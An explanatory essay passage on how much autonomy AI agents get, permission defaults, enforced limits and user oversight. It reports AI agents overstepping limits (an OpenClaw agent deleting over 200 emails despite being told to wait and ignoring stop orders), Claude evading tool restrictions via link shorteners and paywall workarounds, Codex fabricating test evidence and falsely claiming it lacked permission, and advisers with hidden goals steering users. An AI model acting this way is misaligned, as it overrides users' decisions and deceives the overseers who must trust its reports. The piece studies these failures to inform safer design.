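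A company can also gain by holding autonomy back. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a single provider that designs a range of AI products, each with a price, a level of available autonomy and a level of interface richness. Available autonomy is the largest share of a task that the user can hand over. Interface richness covers the tools for instructing and supervising the agent, such as templates, permission settings, activity logs and approval controls.

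Users differ in their "readiness", meaning how much they would gain from delegation without errors. Each user knows her own readiness, but the provider doesn't. Only the agent has an estimate of how reliable it will be on the task. The user gets a payoff of 1 for work she does herself. For work she delegates, she can expect

x − 1/(κθI)

where x is her readiness, θ is the agent's reliability on this task, κ is the general precision of the technology and I is the richness of the interface. The fraction is the expected loss from errors, so better tools reduce it.

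The agent in the model offers to continue whenever this expression is above zero. The user would want the agent to continue only if the expression is above 1, because she could get 1 by doing the work herself. If her readiness is 2 and κ and I are both 1, an agent with a reliability of 0.75 has an expected loss of 1.33, which leaves her 0.67. The agent offers to continue, although she would do better without it. She can't observe its reliability, so she has to base her decision on the average quality of all the agents that would make the same offer.

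Caro-Burnett proves that, under certain conditions, the most profitable product range gives readier users at least as much autonomy and at least as rich an interface as less ready users. The result holds, for example, if users do not become scarcer as readiness rises and reliability follows a similarly regular pattern. The least ready users may get a basic product with no delegation. Autonomy and interface richness rise together because people who delegate more work gain more from having it done accurately.

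A provider may limit autonomy on cheaper products even when extra autonomy would be safe, legal and inexpensive to supply. An invented example shows why. A provider with no costs has two customers, a heavy user who values full autonomy at $50 and a light user who values it at $15. The provider also sells a limited version.

| | Worth to light user | Worth to heavy user | Price of limited version | Highest price for full autonomy | Revenue |
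|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous limited version | $10 | $20 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Restricted limited version | $6 | $8 | $6 | $48 | $54 |

If the limited version is generous, the heavy user can buy it for $10 and come out $10 ahead. The company therefore can't charge her more than $40 for full autonomy, or she would choose the limited version instead. Making the limited version worse earns the company $4 more but leaves the light user with a less useful agent.

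Real products show some of this pattern. Caro-Burnett scored 35 AI products and deployments in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and interface richness, rising to 0.90 among 14 general-purpose commercial ones. He chose the examples himself and scored them with ChatGPT's help, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. OpenAI's "dots" also fit. They are always-on agents, released in September 2026 to subscribers on OpenAI's more expensive plans, and users define what they may do alone.

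The model explains how much autonomy a company might sell, but not what the default setting should be. It assumes that users compare all the products and pick the one that suits them, so inertia doesn't affect their choice. It also assumes that they perfectly carry out whatever they don't delegate, and it treats oversight tools only as a way to make the agent more accurate. But a beginner on a cheap plan may want an activity log to find out what the agent did with her bank card. If companies reserve the best logs and approval controls for expensive products, she may not get them.

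### Four places to start

A designer can start everyone with prompts, start everyone with few or none, make each user choose, or begin with prompts and remove them as the user gains experience. No study has randomly assigned users of a real agent to these four designs, so the evidence for each comes from other sources.

| Starting point | What the Lisbon traveller meets | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
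|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious default | A prompt for each form, email and payment | Most Claude Code users loosened it; paid testers missed most dangerous commands | How much harm it prevents for people who keep it |
| Permissive default | Bookings go ahead, perhaps after an automatic check | Flagged Claude Code sessions had less serious harm with the reviewer, but users had chosen their own mode | How many people notice the default and change it |
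| Forced choice | A question she must answer before the agent starts | People who wrote rules in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" | A comparison with a preselected setting |
| Widening autonomy | Many prompts at first, fewer later | Experienced Claude Code users turned prompts off more often | A trial in which the product does the widening |

Under a cautious default, the agent asks before it spends money, so even a user who has never thought about permissions knows when it is about to spend hers. But if the prompts are so frequent that she turns them all off in the first week, she ends up with less protection than a milder default would have given her.

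Since 14 September 2026, when someone newly connects medical records or fitness data to ChatGPT, their general plugin setting applies. If they have never changed that setting, ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI defended this more permissive default by saying that more than 70% of people using the health feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data this way. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

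Choosing the default that most users prefer is reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to reverse. With medical data, the minority who want to be asked may care much more than the majority who don't. New users who want to be asked now have to find the setting, and they may not do so until ChatGPT has mentioned a diagnosis in an answer they were showing to someone else.

With forced choice, the designer preselects nothing and so doesn't have to guess what users want. The large meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with forced choice, so it doesn't show how well this works. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment, where participants' preference for "ask" suggests that many people would pick a cautious setting if a product made them decide. But they then approved most of the overreach they were asked about, so making people choose a setting doesn't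 make them attentive afterwards.

Set-up is also an awkward time to choose, because the traveller knows least then about what the agent does well and wants to get on with booking. She could more easily answer a question about real cases, such as "Should the agent ask before buying something you can't cancel?", than one about permission modes.

A default that gradually widens the AI's autonomy delays the decision about how much to delegate until the user has some experience. The existing figures come from Claude Code users who loosened their own settings. Experienced users turned prompts off more often, but we can't tell from these figures whether they were right to. A product that loosened the settings automatically would need a way to measure when users were ready. The number of approvals is a poor measure because people also approve things when they are tired.

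Corrections would be a better measure if the product counted them separately for each kind of action. If the traveller had checked several hotel bookings and changed none, the agent could offer to reserve refundable rooms without asking, but that record would not justify booking non-refundable flights without asking. If she had never opened the bookings, the lack of corrections would not show that they were what she wanted.

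## What must the AI itself do for the user's choice to hold?

If the Lisbon traveller sets a spending cap, the payment software can refuse any charge that exceeds it. No software can enforce "ask me if you're not sure what I'd want" in the same way, because the model has to recognise that it isn't sure. For anything the software around the model doesn't enforce, the user relies on the model to keep to the task, ask when her goal is unclear, and report truthfully what it did and assumed.

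### An instruction and an enforced limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

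Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering the agent by instant message to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Fortune (2026) reports that the episode briefly made her the most talked-about person at Meta, partly because her job is to make AI do what people intend.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during "compaction", in which an agent shortens the record of a long session so that the model can still process it. Dataconomy reports that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which removed Yue's safety constraints. If that is right, the agent carried on without her instruction because the shortened record no longer contained it. These accounts all rest on Yue's own posts, but the explanation is plausible, since Claude Code can lose a limit set in conversation in the same way.

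Compaction would also explain why weeks of testing gave no warning, since the test inbox was presumably too small to trigger it. Giving an agent more autonomy after a run of good results could be the same mistake if the later tasks are longer than the earlier ones.

Yue could have had an enforced limit instead. If the mailbox had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, the wording of her request wouldn't have mattered. The email software could also have held every deletion until she confirmed it on a screen the agent couldn't operate. Her orders to stop, like her first instruction, worked only if the model read and followed them. A button that shuts down the program doesn't depend on the model, but she had no such button on her phone.

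The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise was no more reliable than the original instruction unless something outside the model enforced it.

Some safeguards combine the two. In Claude Code, a "hook" is a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before every command. PagerDuty, a software company, cites Anthropic's advice to use hooks for things that must happen "every time with zero exceptions". PagerDuty's hook ran on every user request and sent the agent a reminder to consult a set of standards first. The software guaranteed that the agent received the reminder, but the agent could still fail to follow it. A hook that blocks deletions would be an enforced limit.

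Users can't replace all their instructions with enforced limits. A ban on deleting email also blocks deletions the user wants, and the traveller can't write a rule about a dinner she has forgotten, so she needs a model that behaves sensibly in situations her rules don't cover.

### When people regret an action that went well

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen studied where people want an agent to stop. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. None had used OpenClaw or a similar agent before. After each task, they used scales from 1 to 5 to rate the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

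| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
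| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust fell noticeably only for the email, which was also the one task where the agent's action reached another person. Privacy and stakes don't explain the drop, because the submission check had the same privacy rating and higher stakes, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with planning a schedule. The researchers labelled the submission check irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could verify its answer before submitting.

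Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust probably fell because the action was both irreversible and visible to others. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways. The study included only one task of this kind, so it can't separate the effect of being unable to take an email back from the embarrassment of a professor reading it.

The researchers call it "delegation regret" when people accept the quality of an agent's work but wish it hadn't acted without their permission. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers therefore attribute the students' regret to the agent exceeding its authority, not to mistakes.

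The results support this only in part. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so the email's quality may have added to the discomfort. The questionnaire also asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited students to describe a risk. The task itself was to send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

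That student had authorised the email, so sending it wasn't overreach, but the student wanted to read it first. An agent can therefore follow a request exactly and still make a decision the user meant to keep. A traveller who says "Write to the couple and tell them I'm coming" may be giving the agent permission to send whatever it writes, or she may expect to read the message first. Showing her the draft takes a few seconds, and the agent then doesn't have to guess which she meant.

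The schedule task called for a different remedy. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. The file was harmless, so they had little reason to want a permission prompt, and one sentence in the agent's reply saying it had saved the file would have been enough.

When asked about safeguards, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. In Yan's experiment, even the group that blocked the most overreach approved about 40% of it, so these students might not have caught a bad email either, though a preview would at least show them the text they had to judge.

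### When the model stops to ask

A model can also protect the user's choices by asking about them. In its February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

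Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The right-hand column below adds what the user could contribute in each case.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Her preference, if the approaches differ in a way she cares about |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Results from systems the agent can't reach; otherwise little |
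| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What she meant |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The credentials, and the decision to share them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Her consent |

The best questions are about facts only the user knows that would change what the agent does. "Do you need to be in Lisbon by a particular time on Friday?" takes five seconds to answer and could save the traveller a £212 ticket. "Which of these three booking sites should I use?" gives her back part of the work she delegated. If she can't judge the options, she may pick one at random and then be responsible for it.

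Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, may affect the numbers.

A bigger gap is that these figures can't include the questions the agent should have asked but didn't. An agent that never considers Friday evening won't ask about it, however often it checks with the user on other matters. Product design also matters, because a user who turns on Claude Code's automatic review to avoid permission prompts may also lose clarifying questions she would have been glad to answer.

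### Keeping the final say but losing the framing

Since more than a third of Claude Code's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, it matters how the agent presents the options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), published in October, reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. The full paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

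Each analyst used Claude Code for about an hour to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding or ending the programme. They had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. The others concerned the method of comparison, which farms to include and whether larger farms should count for more.

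For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told it to make the best honest case for that option, but to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

Analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some had no opinion to begin with, and following a knowledgeable assistant is reasonable when both options are sound. But among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

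The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Poor memory was not the cause, since they recalled most of their decisions accurately.

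Timing may explain part of the effect. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Human colleagues who speak first in a meeting can also anchor the discussion.

The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly an ordinary agent argues for one side, because this one had instructions to do so. The analysts also didn't know farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. But models also favor certain options without being told to. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Assigning sides by coin flip at least pushes different users in different directions, whereas with an ordinary agent, thousands of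 people could reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

The argument for using the agent is also strong. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that analyses done without AI took longer and that 55% of them had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The analysts who used it therefore gained accuracy but gave up choices they could have made differently.

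Delegating more doesn't always make the work more accurate. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of the test.

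The judgment-calls study is a warning for anyone who leaves the work to an agent and keeps only the final say. Suppose the traveller's agent offers her a £212 flight on Friday night and a £340 flight on Friday morning, and recommends the first because it "saves £128 and still gets you there before the ceremony". She presses "Approve". The recommendation is true, but it covers only the price and the ceremony and leaves out the dinner. Checking only for errors won't help much with choices like these, because the agent's option is usually defensible.

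She can avoid some of this by deciding what matters before she asks. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes adding a similar request to a coding agent's file of standing instructions, so that the agent points out its choices and explains why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes little effort, but the model may not follow this instruction either. Tools that reveal choices the agent didn't mention would offer a second check.

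Being satisfied with an AI's advice doesn't protect users from being misled. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. In the financial scenarios, they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79–87% of the people they advised still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Most people couldn't tell that these advisers, unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial, were working against them.

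### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In January 2026, Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles.

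Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how the Spec defines its values. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports a new principle that the model should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop it (*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026). Yue's agent failed to cooperate in this way.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
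|---|---|---|
| Scope | Serve the intent behind an instruction, within limits set by OpenAI and the developer; consider the foreseeable consequences of actions | Stay within what people have asked for and authorised; read requests neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Respect people's right to make the decisions that are theirs; flag a course that looks mistaken |
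| Honesty about actions | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about | Be honest about what it did and didn't do; avoid false impressions, including through selective emphasis |

The two documents agree on most of this. Anthropic's is more explicit about authorisation and advises Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's has a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

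Using context in this way can help or harm the user. An agent that uses the traveller's messages might notice the Friday dinner, but it might also see that she bought insurance on her last two trips and add it again without asking. In both cases the agent is trying to serve her intent, so it still has to distinguish a fact that bears on the task from a guess that expands it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

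These documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring other ways to train them, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Anthropic's models also fall short of its aims on scope. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. In other cases, Claude got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact. These examples don't show how often such things happen, but they matter for enforced limits, because a limit that blocks one route protects the user only if the software also blocks the others or the model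 doesn't look for them.

Honesty about actions is just as important, because users often have only the agent's report to go on. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists in 2026, argues that someone who delegates data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. All three are much easier to check when the agent's record is accurate.

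An AI can fabricate the evidence a user requests to check its work. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from mid-2025 in which danluu, a programmer, asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. When danluu asked for a video made with the full working software, Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered one from a simpler test setup. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. danluu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the evidence was fake, because Codex had built an artificial environment that made the bug appear.

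This is a single case, and the model is more than a year old. The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still considered the work a huge time saver. But the user doubted the answer and asked for evidence, as careful oversight requires, and the agent supplied evidence that looked convincing. Only a test the agent hadn't prepared exposed the problem. The traveller could likewise look up her booking on the airline's website instead of trusting a screenshot from the agent.
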